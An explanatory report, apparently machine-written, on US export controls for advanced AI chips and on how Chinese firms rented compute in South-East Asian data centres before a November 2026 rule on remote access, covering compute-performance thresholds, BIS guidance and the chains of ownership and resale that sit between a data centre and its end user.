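# Export controls and AI computing power hosted in third countries

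## US controls on AI chips and the renting of computing power

Export controls require sellers to get a government's permission before selling certain goods, software and technology abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied such controls to the most powerful AI chips, chiefly to keep them from China. The US company Nvidia designs many of these chips, which developers use by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. Developers do not have to own the chips, because companies in many countries rent out computing power, known in the industry as "compute", over the internet.

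Until November 2026, a Chinese company that needed a US licence to buy an advanced Nvidia chip, and had little hope of getting one, could rent the same chip in a South-East Asian data centre without a licence. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. Writing in May 2026, Tan called such rentals "perfectly legal". Since 19 November 2026, a US rule on remote access, meaning the use of a chip over a network without possessing it, has required licences for large arrangements of this kind. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), considers the rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments contestable.

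### Items, movements and licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the controls through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover items with both civilian and military uses. The regulations sort controlled items by classification number, with 3A090 covering advanced chips and 4A090 covering computers that contain them, such as AI servers. Some chips and servers are listed under other numbers for other reasons, such as performing encryption. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) identifies these products in paragraphs ending in ".z" under nine other classifications, so a server with a second function is still subject to the chip controls.

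Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips, so a law that covered only shipments from the United States would miss them. The EAR cover these chips through the foreign direct product rule. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a foreign-made chip or server in the relevant classifications comes under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or of a plant that is itself such a product or has a major component that is. Chip factories depend so heavily on American tools and design software that practically every leading AI chip meets one of these tests. The rule applies to shipments to any country. The EAR also cover US-origin chips wherever they are and, as a general rule, foreign-built machines in which controlled US parts make up more than 25 per cent of the value, or 10 per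 cent for a few destinations.

Whether an item under US jurisdiction needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the people involved and the intended use. The duty to obtain one normally arises when someone moves the item or hands it over. Shipping a server from California to Malaysia is an export, and sending it on from Malaysia to China is a reexport. Changing its end user or end use within Malaysia is an in-country transfer under the EAR. A customer in Shanghai who logs in to the server does none of these things in the ordinary sense, because the server does not move and the same company still holds it. BIS advisory opinions on cloud computing in 2009 and 2014 broadly followed this reasoning.

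A licence is BIS's authorisation for a particular export, reexport or other regulated activity. A "license exception" lets a company proceed without a licence if it meets stated conditions. An applicant's chances of getting a licence depend largely on which review policy BIS applies. BIS usually refuses applications under a presumption of denial and usually grants them under a presumption of approval. Under case-by-case review, it starts with neither presumption.

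Many of the requirements apply only where the exporter has "knowledge" of a forbidden destination, user or use. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines knowledge more broadly than the everyday word, to include awareness of a high probability that something is so. The authorities may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts, so a seller who strongly suspects that a buyer is a front may still be liable after taking care not to ask. Sellers are in a much stronger legal position if they made reasonable enquiries and found nothing, even if the chips later end up with a restricted company.

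### Measuring computing power

To decide which chips need a licence, regulators need a measure of power that works across designs. One commenter told the Bureau of Industry and Security that only a small group of experts could understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed, but rewrote 3A090 in October 2023 to simplify the calculation. The resulting measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

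MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The formula doubles MacTOPS because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately, so 2 × MacTOPS matches the speed on a manufacturer's data sheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips work faster on shorter, less precise numbers, and the formula offsets this by multiplying speed by length. If a chip handles several lengths, the highest result counts. The calculation uses the speed for ordinary "dense" data, not the doubled speed that manufacturers advertise for data in which many values are zero.

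For example, the fastest version of Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 494.7 trillion multiply-accumulates. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.7 × 16, or about 15,830. On 8-bit numbers, the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP is the same. A White House estimate cited in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) is similar, equating 26.9 million TPP with roughly 1,700 advanced chips, or about 15,800 each. Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the top tier of 3A090, and the H100 has more than three times that.

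A cluster's aggregate TPP is the sum of its chips' TPP, so a thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. This measures capacity, not use, so an idle chip counts as much as a busy one. TPP also leaves out memory. Nvidia's later H200 has practically the same TPP as the H100, but its larger and faster memory makes it better at running large models.

### The controls from 2022 to 2025

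BIS issued the first of these controls on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China, and restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers. A separate part covered chipmaking equipment. Because the chip controls depended mainly on where the chips were going, a Chinese company could still buy them through a subsidiary in another country and keep them there.

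The October 2023 rule, which took effect on 17 November, closed most of that gap. It based the licence requirement on the location of the buyer's headquarters as well as the place of delivery. The requirement now covered any company that had its headquarters, or whose ultimate parent had its headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5 (countries under a US arms embargo, including China). BIS reviewed applications for D:5 destinations and Macau under a presumption of denial. The rule also extended the chip controls to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, except for some close partners. This added much of the Middle East and Central Asia, generally with a presumption of approval.

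Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand were not in those groups. A data-centre company in any of these countries could import advanced chips without a licence if it had no parent in a restricted country. The new test applied to the location of the company's headquarters, not its customers' headquarters.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published a much broader scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security described its purpose as regulating the global spread of the most advanced AI models and of large clusters of chips. It set up a worldwide licence requirement and sorted countries into three groups, as Morrison Foerster explain. Eighteen partners, such as Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, could receive chips almost freely. China and the other embargoed countries stayed under the existing tight restrictions. Everyone else, including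 Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, faced limits on quantity:

- An ordinary buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year under a licence exception.
- A company with its headquarters outside the restricted countries could apply for a trusted status that allowed it the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027.
- Companies from partner countries could seek a broader status, but had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power within the partner group and could put less than 7 per cent in any one country outside it.

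The rule also introduced the first US export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. This control applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The caps on chips mattered more for offshore hosting because they would have limited how many chips could accumulate in a country such as Malaysia, regardless of who rented them.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the caps, but on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. In August 2026, BIS's published definitions still referred to the classification for model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, companies were unsure which parts of the rule still applied, because some only restated earlier guidance. BIS formally withdrew most of the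 rule in November 2026, but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips.

Meanwhile, controls on sales to China itself had loosened. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued in January, moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that this reopened a path for H200 sales. Conditions set out in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume sold for use in the United States. They also require the recipient to screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access, a condition the Bureau attached to these sales months before it wrote a general rule on remote use.

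The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 29 September announced an executive order replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence", and federal documents now use "Super Intelligence" or "SI". The "advanced SI semiconductors" in the November rule are AI chips of the kind BIS was already controlling, and the name does not imply superhuman ability. Usage is still uneven. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies still write "AI", and the November rule itself still calls its predecessor the AI Diffusion Rule.

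### Why computing power counts as a military matter

The Bureau of Industry and Security justified its chip controls in 2023 by stating that models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that China seeks such chips to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds cyber-espionage, disruptive cyberattacks, algorithmic theft and disinformation, and refers to running models as well as training them. These concerns extend to civilian customers, because an army could later use a commercial laboratory's model. Chips are also easier to count and withhold than the knowledge of how to train a model.

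The argument would apply little to rented chips if the military value of chips lay mainly in those installed in weapons. Tan accepts that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions still need physical chips on hand, but considers cloud computing more than sufficient for training leading models and for intelligence analysis. If Tan is right, a licence requirement for the chip alone does not cover much of what it was meant to prevent.

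Tan also reports the view that INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be enough to adapt an existing leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. A cluster of that size may still be useful for running models, which is one reason a threshold based on training alone would be too narrow. Commercial use is a further difficulty, because the same hardware that trains a model for intelligence work can also rank videos or products. BIS partly acknowledges this in its November rule, which exempts commercial recommender systems on the ground that they do not pose the same threat. The January decision on the H200 is harder to reconcile with the military argument. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that Washington sent mixed signals that month by easing direct sales while Congress was considering limits on remote access.

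### Smuggling, subsidiaries and rental

A Chinese company that wants computing power from restricted chips can obtain it from abroad in three main ways, which are often conflated in public debate.

Smugglers bring the chips themselves into China. They buy them for a permitted destination, then ship them onward without the required reexport licence. This was illegal well before the latest rule, and the problem is detecting it and enforcing the law. Once the chips arrive, the United States has little ability to see how they are used or to recover them.

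When a Chinese group buys chips through an overseas subsidiary, the chips may never enter China. The group sets up or acquires a company in, for example, Singapore, and that company buys and operates the servers. Since November 2023 the subsidiary has needed a licence, because the chip rules depend on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. Enforcement requires tracing ownership, which can be difficult when shareholdings are layered or the group controls the company by means other than shares.

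Renting lets a Chinese company use chips it does not possess. A compute provider with no parent company in a restricted country buys and keeps the chips and sells access to them, and the customer receives only the results of the computation. Before November 2026 this usually required no US licence, which is why the Institute for Security and Technology called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. In its press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule's purpose was to close this path through third countries. Unlike a smuggler, a provider can end the customer's access to the chips, and a government with authority over the provider can order it to do so.

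The data centre may even be in the United States. Selling a chip to a company operating there is not an export, so BIS has few tools to control who uses it remotely. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably rent there too but prefer third countries, where Washington has less legal and practical ability to collect intelligence, though evidence of renting in the United States is thin. In a third country, distinguishing a genuine rental from a disguised purchase requires finding out who owns the servers, because the company whose name is on the building may not own any of them.

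## Who owns, houses and uses a hosted cluster

In a hosted cluster, one company houses AI servers that another company uses. Several more companies may come between the two, each with its own contracts. This is partly because developing land, running a cooling plant and selling computing time are different businesses, and partly because of export law. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restated in May the licence requirement for companies with a Chinese ultimate parent. Because of that requirement, a Chinese group without a licence could lawfully use advanced chips in Malaysia before November 2026 only if somebody else owned them.

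### From the land to the workload

The landowner or developer owns the site and often the shell of the building, and sells or leases them. It may know very little beyond who its tenant is and, if it arranged the grid connection, how much power the site can draw. Morgan Lewis' *Data Center Lease Considerations*, a guide for lawyers, describes leases under which the tenant does nearly all the maintenance and operation. Tenants often prefer these leases when they want to keep the landlord out after the shell is built.

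The data-centre operator owns or leases the building, including its generators and cooling plant, and charges tenants to use them. Many operators are also developers. DayOne, a Singapore company with large sites in Johor, generally acquires land and power to meet customers' needs and then builds (Zheng 2026, *字节撑起近七成生意，数据中心DayOne 赴美上市遇冷？*). Such an operator mainly sells reserved power. DayOne leases space, power and cooling by the megawatt to large customers, who install their own servers, according to a summary of the company's prospectus (Yang 2026, *数据中心建造商 DayOne 冲刺纳斯达克*).

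An operator can observe a tenant's physical operations because it meters the electricity and controls the doors. AI servers are easy to distinguish from ordinary ones because they draw far more power per cabinet, often need liquid cooling and are very heavy. Nautilus' *What Happens to Your Colo Contracts When a Tenant Upgrades*, a supplier's advice to operators, warns that a full rack of Nvidia's DGX servers with its cooling unit can exceed 2,000 pounds (about 900 kilograms). But the operator cannot learn from any of this who is logging in. The operator also may not control the building. GDS Holdings' *Form 20-F*, the 2024 annual report of the Shanghai-based company from which DayOne separated, has a category for halls that GDS leases wholesale from other operators and sublets to its own customers.

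A colocation tenant rents space, power and cooling for servers. Morgan Lewis' *Activating the Colo Model* (2026) points out that the tenant signs a contract with the operator and keeps control of the equipment. If the tenant doesn't use the servers itself, it earns its money from the customers who do. It can have a complete inventory of the machines in its hall and still not know what they are computing.

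The chip owner is often the same company as the tenant, but it can also be a leasing firm, or a company that investors set up to hold the servers as security for a loan. The owner signs the purchase contract, takes delivery and earns rent or lease instalments. Its records show serial numbers, locations and payments. Until November 2026, the owner was the company whose parentage mattered most under the chip rules, because it received the goods. A leasing firm that owns the chips may have no technical access to the servers.

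The compute provider runs the servers and sells access to them. It signs a lease or hosting agreement with the companies beneath it and service contracts with its customers, and it usually charges by the chip-hour (one chip for one hour). Egan and Heim (2023) noted in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that providers already know from this billing how much computing power each customer uses, and can convert chip-hours into a total number of operations. At the time, US cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before granting access to advanced chips. Tan reports that providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, partly to protect privacy, but that they have the technical means to do so.

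The contracting customer signs the service contract and pays the bills. It may be the user, another company in the user's group or a reseller that earns a margin. GDS's annual report defines "contracting customers" to include intermediaries that sign at the end user's request. GDS then serves the end user through the intermediary's agreement, so it knows who the user is. With resale, however, the supplier can be left knowing only the reseller's name. Resale also happens on a very large scale among well-known companies. According to Analysys Mason (2025), CoreWeave, a US company that rents out Nvidia chips, earned over 60 per cent of its 2024 revenue from Microsoft. Microsoft in turn sells cloud services to its own customers.

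The team that runs the workload usually owns none of the hardware. Its employer holds the data, the code and the finished model, and earns money from the model or a product it supports. The employer may have signed only the reseller's terms of service. The team's engineers are the only people in the chain who are certain to know what the computation is for, and they almost certainly know which group they work for.

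### Contract forms and what they reveal

The type of contract largely determines how much of the user's activity a supplier can observe. In a wholesale lease, the tenant rents a private suite, hall or building with dedicated power, typically a megawatt or more. According to Inflect, a marketplace for data-centre space, these leases usually last five to fifteen years, and tenants run the power distribution and cooling inside their own space. The Uptime Institute (2025) describes two arrangements for long-term deployments. In a "build-to-suit" deal, the provider builds the whole facility to the customer's specification and leases it to the customer, typically for more than a decade. In a "powered shell" deal, the provider supplies the exterior, utility power and network access, and the customer fits out the inside.

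Smaller tenants use ordinary colocation, in a hall they share with others. In both cases the customer brings the servers. Under the other three forms in the table, the provider supplies them.

| Contract | What the customer gets | What the supplier can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale lease | A suite, hall or building with power and cooling | Total power use, heat, deliveries and visitors |
| Colocation | Cabinets or a locked cage in a shared hall | The same, often cabinet by cabinet |
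| Dedicated cluster | Sole use of a fixed group of servers | Number of chips, how busy they are, volume of network traffic |
| Bare-metal rental | Whole servers, on which the customer installs its own software | Account details, hours, traffic and hardware faults, but not normally the programs |
| Managed cloud | Computing time on a system that the provider's software runs | Accounts, jobs, storage and, technically, much of the content |

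The categories overlap. For example, a dedicated cluster may consist of bare-metal servers. The provider can then tell that 2,000 chips are running day and night, but not what they are running.

How much a supplier knows about its customer depends mostly on the size and length of the contract, rather than on how much of the computing it can observe. A wholesale operator sees almost nothing of the computing, but it may spend months negotiating with a tenant and examining the tenant's accounts. A managed cloud provider can log every job on an account and still have only a name and a payment method for the person who opened it.

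Each resale weakens that knowledge, because a company deals only with its own supplier and customer. Tan Ai Leng (2026), in *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*, used filings at the Companies Commission of Malaysia to identify the Singapore parent of a Malaysian company on the US Entity List, which names foreign parties that cannot receive controlled items unless the supplier has a licence. Such filings can reveal a company's owners but not its customers, because company registers record shareholders and directors, not purchases of computing time. An operator could therefore trace a tenant to a respectable parent in Singapore and still not know who uses the computing power after several resales.

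### Why operators let capacity before they build it

A data centre costs a great deal before it earns anything. Zheng reports that in the first half of 2026, DayOne spent $3.11 billion on fixed assets, land rights and advance payments for construction. That was about six times its revenue, and its operations generated only $14 million in net cash. Investors and lenders must cover the difference, and they want to know who will pay the rent. GDS publishes a "pre-commitment rate", the share of space under construction for which customers have already signed. When DayOne announced more than $2 billion of new equity in January 2026, it tied the money to about one gigawatt of secured customer commitments.

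The contracts are strict because the financing depends on them. DayOne's generally run for ten to fifteen years on "take-or-pay" terms, according to Yang, so the customer pays for reserved capacity whether or not it uses it. The most valuable customer is an anchor tenant, a large company that signs early and whose rent supports the borrowing. One unnamed customer, which The Information identified as ByteDance, provided about 69 per cent of DayOne's revenue in 2025 and again in the first half of 2026. Losing a tenant of that size would threaten the business, so the operator has little commercial reason to ask unwelcome questions. DayOne has reduced its dependence somewhat, and the same customer accounts for less than half of its future contracts.

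Lenders treat chips and buildings differently. Telecom Ramblings' *Why colos are moving up the stack into bare metal and GPUaaS* reports that CoreWeave paid around 15 per cent interest on its first chip-backed loan facility, in 2023, and nearly 11 per cent on its second. Data-centre property has been investment-grade collateral since 2018, but no loan secured on chips reached investment grade until March 2026. A building stays useful through several generations of hardware, while chips lose value as better ones arrive, though used H100s still sell for about 60 per cent of their original price. Separating the two lets cautious lenders finance the building while others take the risk on the servers. It also puts another company between the operator and the user.

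In the resulting structure, according to *Neoclouds*, from the newsletter measuredai, landlords own the power, specialist chip-rental companies ("neoclouds") hold the lease and customers guarantee the rent. These commitments can differ in length. A provider may owe rent on a hall for twelve years, while Tan reports that Chinese customers in South-East Asia reserve computing power for five to seven. The provider then has to find new customers for the remaining years or persuade the first one to stay. This favours customers who will take a large block for as long as possible.

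Chinese technology groups met that description. They needed capacity abroad for their overseas businesses as well as for AI, and they could commit to hundreds of megawatts at a time. Their demand came as Singapore's moratorium on new data centres was sending developers across the border to Johor. Gulf Times' *Malaysia’s data centre boom faces scrutiny over power, water, community impact* (2026) reports $35 billion of investment in Johor after the moratorium. DayOne markets Singapore, Johor and the nearby Indonesian island of Batam as a single region, and has about a third of that market by customer bookings. According to 智东西's *字节的算力供应商，要IPO了* (2026), Singapore offers fast connections, Johor offers cheap land and power, and Batam offers room to expand. Thailand, where operators have concentrated in and around Bangkok, gave the same customers another large site outside China. Zheng attributes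 most of DayOne's recent growth to new capacity in Johor, Batam and Thailand.

Speed also mattered. Yang reports that DayOne uses prefabricated modules to deliver a data centre in 8.5 to 12 months, and builds and runs it for 20 to 30 per cent less than foreign competitors. Fast delivery may matter more than lower rent to a customer that wants servers running within a year.

None of this shows how much of the Chinese demand was for restricted chips. ByteDance had booked 838 megawatts from DayOne in Malaysia, Thailand and Finland by September 2026, and according to Yang the capacity was for video and e-commerce. Those businesses use AI heavily, but they also need storage and ordinary servers that no chip rule covers. Megawatts booked by Chinese companies are therefore a poor measure of offshore AI computing, although they show how much operators had come to rely on these customers.

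That reliance is now a problem for financing. A Johor property consultant said in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) that money could be hard to find for projects that rely mainly on Chinese tenants or cannot show how they will meet the US requirements. A former manager of a Malaysian project, speaking anonymously, said that up to half of the signed future capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen". That is his own estimate, but lenders who relied on long contracts with Chinese customers have reason to reassess those contracts.

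### An invented example: a 10-megawatt hall

A hypothetical operator in Johor has a hall that can supply 10 megawatts to servers. If each Nvidia H100 uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the network, the hall can power about 7,000 of them, with an aggregate TPP of about 111 million.

Four companies stand between the building and the user. The operator leases the whole hall to a Malaysian company for twelve years, and that company buys the servers with a bank loan. As the chip owner, it rents the complete cluster to a compute provider in Singapore for five years. The provider rents 2,000 of the chips to a reseller for two years as bare-metal servers. The reseller's customer is a young Singapore company whose ultimate parent is in Shanghai. The customer's engineers use the chips to train a model.

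| Company | Its customer | What it can observe | Would it know the user's ultimate parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Chip owner | Power use, deliveries, visitors | No |
| Chip owner | Compute provider | Serial numbers, location, payments | No |
| Compute provider | Reseller | Chip-hours, network addresses, requests for technical help | Not from its contract, though it might suspect |
| Reseller | The Singapore company | Company documents, contacts, source of payment | Yes, if it looked beyond the Singapore registration |

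The user's 2,000 chips have an aggregate TPP of nearly 32 million. Morrison Foerster give the threshold in the November rule as 12 million, which is about 760 H100s, or little more than a tenth of the chips in this hall. The rule depends on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters and on what the supplier knows. Here the company best placed to identify the parent owns no chips and has never dealt with the operator. The compute provider faces more legal risk than the table may suggest, because "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. If its support staff routinely answer questions from engineers in Shanghai, it may struggle to claim that it didn't know.

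Revenue is distributed just as unevenly. measuredai cites a rental index that put an H100 on a one-year term at about $2.65 an hour in May 2026. At that price, 7,000 chips in constant use would bring in about $162 million a year. DayOne's revenue and billed capacity for the first half of 2026 imply that the operator of a hall this size would earn at least $1.5 million per megawatt a year, or about $15 million. The reseller and the compute provider would lose income first if the authorities cut off the user. The operator could still claim its rent from the chip owner, and would lose income only if those losses led the chip owner to stop paying.

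If the cluster had been built for this one user, and the chip owner's bank had refused to lend on the strength of a small reseller's promise to pay, the bank might have asked for a guarantee from the group in Shanghai. The bank and the chip owner would then have known the user's ultimate parent before the first server arrived.

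## Why use after import fell outside export screening

Even if the bank and the chip owner in that example had both known that the user belonged to a Shanghai group, nobody in the chain would have needed a licence for the rental under the usual reading of US law before November 2026. The export rules applied to sales and shipments of chips, and the Shanghai group had bought none. This reading is based largely on a four-page letter that BIS wrote in January 2009.

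### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

The letter is an advisory opinion, BIS's written answer to a question about how its rules apply to particular facts. The enquirer asked whether the EAR covered the sale of computing capacity over the internet. BIS (2009) answered that they did not, because the EAR apply to commodities, software and technology, and the provider does not send its customer any of these.

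A provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. It was also not normally the exporter of the customer's results, because the customer gained the main benefit from sending them abroad. The enquirer had told BIS that the provider could not see which applications its customers ran, and BIS did not ask for any monitoring to make up for that.

The exemption covered only the service. A provider that sent a customer unpublished technical instructions, or controlled software to install, could still be exporting them. BIS also warned that Treasury sanctions might require a licence for services to some countries and people, and that different facts could lead to a different answer.

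BIS extended the reasoning to hosted software in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned online stores whose foreign customers use a program on a US server without downloading it. BIS found no export of software, because the customer sends data to the server and gets processed data back. In its view, using an item's functions over a network was different from receiving the item. The finding applied even to certain encryption software used by foreign governments.

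The industry had little to rely on besides the two opinions. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) noted that the EAR did not directly discuss cloud computing and that BIS was the only principal US export agency with formal guidance on it. Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) reported that BIS still placed no restrictions on compute providers when it rewrote the chip controls in October 2023, although it invited comments on possible rules for them. Three years later, Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) still cited the two opinions to explain why data centres had been free to offer remote access to customers who could not have bought the hardware.

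This reasoning works well when the sensitive item is the machine or the code, but less well for AI training. In 2009 BIS treated the results of a computation as the customer's own data, of no special concern to the provider. When the computation trains an AI model, the result is the model, and BIS says it controls the chips because of what such models can do.

### One sale to a Malaysian provider

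Imagine that in June 2024 a US manufacturer sells servers containing 2,000 H100 chips to a Malaysian compute provider with Malaysian owners. Before shipping them, the manufacturer has to settle a handful of questions:

- Do the chip controls apply to the servers? They do, because the H100 is far above the top-tier threshold.
- Does the destination require a licence? Malaysia does not.
- Where are the headquarters of the buyer and its ultimate parent? Both are in Malaysia.
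- Is any company in the transaction on the Entity List? None is.
- Does the manufacturer know, in the broad sense the EAR give that word, that somebody will send the servers on to China or use them for weapons or military intelligence? It has no reason to think so.

The manufacturer can therefore ship without a licence. A cautious company would probably ask who the provider's customers will be, but a commercial customer's Chinese nationality would not by itself create a licence requirement. For export purposes, the provider is the end user of the servers because it will possess and run them, while its customers are buying a service.

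The screening ends when the sale does, and later events do not turn a sale made in good faith into a violation.

In June 2025 a company from Shanghai signs a two-year contract to use all 2,000 chips. The servers stay where they are, and the provider still owns them. Under the 2009 opinion, the provider does not have to ask where the customer comes from, and it has no reason to tell the manufacturer. BIS receives no application or report, so it may never learn about the customer.

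The answer would have been much the same for a customer on the Entity List. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), by the think tank CNAS and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains that the EAR's controls on items, end uses and end users applied to goods, software and technology, and so did not cover the sale of computing time. CSET adds that the EAR's due-diligence duties did not apply to such services either.

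If the Shanghai company had bought the servers and left them in the same racks, the provider would have needed a licence, because the sale would have been an in-country transfer to a company headquartered in China. The company's engineers might log in to the same machines from the same office whether it rented or bought them. US law treated the two contracts differently because only the sale changed who owned the servers.

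The rental arguably also needed a licence. An in-country transfer includes a change of end user, and a company that takes over a whole cluster for two years looks rather like a new end user. BIS had limited its answer to the 2009 enquiry to shared systems that sent each job to whatever machines were free, so the answer applied less clearly to a dedicated cluster. But few companies seem to have acted on this argument, and BIS did not publicly apply it to AI chips until May 2025.

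### What BIS told exporters to ask from May 2025

On 13 May 2025, the day BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, it also published advice on selling AI chips, *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). A manufacturer that followed this advice would have asked the Malaysian provider many more questions. BIS recommended checking when the customer was incorporated, who owned it and whether its line of business matched the order. It also suggested asking the data centre to confirm in writing that it had the power, cooling and space to run the servers, and sending staff or independent auditors to verify this.

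The guidance also covered the provider's own customers. BIS advised sellers to obtain a statement that the provider was not giving companies headquartered in China access to advanced chips for training AI models. If a provider would not or could not confirm that none of its users were headquartered in China, BIS considered this a "red flag", a warning sign that the seller should resolve before going ahead. The red flag applied even to Chinese users whose work needed no licence. From then on, a provider that already had Chinese customers could find it harder to buy chips, even if serving those customers was lawful.

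If a provider signed its first Chinese customer a year after the purchase, its statement to the seller had still been true at the time. BIS recommended that buyers promise to comply with the EAR and to pass the requirements on to others in any later reexport or in-country transfer, but an ordinary rental was not generally understood to be either. BIS did not recommend that sellers check a provider's customers again after installation.

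BIS also advised extra scrutiny of data centres able to run 10 megawatts or more of AI servers, the size of the hall in the earlier example. A customer renting enough H100s to reach the threshold BIS chose in November 2026 would need little more than one megawatt. A provider could therefore rent out a substantial cluster from a data centre well below 10 megawatts, although size was a reasonable guide to where a very large training run might take place.

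### Weapons and military-intelligence work

Providers still faced some limits on whom they could serve and for what purpose. In 2009 BIS pointed out that the EAR also restrict some activities of "US persons", including services. A US person needed a licence before doing work that they knew would directly assist missile development in certain countries, or chemical or biological weapons anywhere. An American cloud company could therefore break the law by renting computing power to a missile designer, even though the rental was not an export.

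"US persons" include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, US companies, and anyone in the United States. According to CSET, an American company's separately established foreign subsidiary is not a US person, although its American employees are. This control did not cover a Malaysian provider with no Americans involved in the business.

CSET and CNAS considered using the US-person rules to restrict cloud services for all customers in China. They thought BIS arguably had the legal authority to do this, but recommended against it under the existing rules. No other country had an equivalent control, so American companies would bear most of the burden, and foreign providers would have a reason to keep Americans out of their China sales teams. Violations would also be hard to prove, because a provider was liable only for what it knew and had no duty to find out where its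 customers were or which chips they used.

BIS went further in a policy statement on AI training, also dated 13 May 2025. The statement is easy to misread as a restriction on all AI training for Chinese companies. BIS (2025) listed three activities that might need a licence when they involved training models for companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau:

- supplying advanced chips to a compute provider that will do the training;
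- an in-country transfer of chips that a provider already has; and
- support by a US person.

But the sentence introducing the list limits all three to cases where there is "knowledge" that the model will serve a weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence end use or end user. The provider still needed no licence if the Shanghai customer was training a model to price insurance, but it did need one if it knew that a Chinese military-intelligence agency would use the customer's model.

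The item on in-country transfers mattered most for the sale in June 2024. It did not depend on an American being involved, so it could apply to the Malaysian provider itself. It also meant that a new use of chips already in the racks could require a licence. BIS called the statement an update to its earlier advisory opinions but did not explain how to reconcile them. Under the 2009 opinion, the customer of a computing service received nothing that the EAR covered. The 2025 statement refers to a "transferee" who uses the chips but does not specify what a remote customer would receive.

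The BIS statement defined training as feeding large amounts of data into a model and using optimisation algorithms to improve its performance. Even on a broad reading, it left out running a finished model for users. Knowledge of the end use was also hard to establish, because a general-purpose model has no single end use when a developer trains it, and a provider renting out bare-metal servers normally cannot see the programs its customers run. A provider would be exposed to liability if its customer was a known military research institute, or if it had deliberately avoided learning the end use. The risk would be much lower if the customer was a commercial laboratory whose model the Chinese army adopted two years later.

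Lawyers paid more attention to the warning at the end. BIS said it might add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that could support weapons or military-intelligence uses for Chinese-headquartered parties, even if nobody had violated the EAR. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) read this as a threat to punish companies that lacked the necessary knowledge or had no other connection with the US rules. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* advised reading "for or on behalf of" as "directly or indirectly", which would cover a customer behind a reseller. Being added to the Entity List could be worse than a fine for a data-centre business that needs new chips every few years.

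According to Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, the May documents were not regulations but still set new expectations of what companies should know and check. Many providers evidently still accepted Chinese customers, as the large rentals that Tan described a year later show, though a cautious provider might well have turned them away.

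### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

Hardly anyone disputed that ordinary rentals were allowed, but for about a year it was unclear whether a Chinese group's foreign subsidiary could buy the chips for itself.

The doubt arose because BIS had rearranged its regulations. The licence requirement for companies with a Chinese ultimate parent began in November 2023 as a separate control on certain buyers, in section 744.23 of the EAR. When the AI Diffusion Rule extended licensing of the most powerful chips to every country, BIS moved the requirement for Chinese-owned buyers of those chips into the worldwide provision, in section 742.6. That provision remained in the regulations after BIS stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025.

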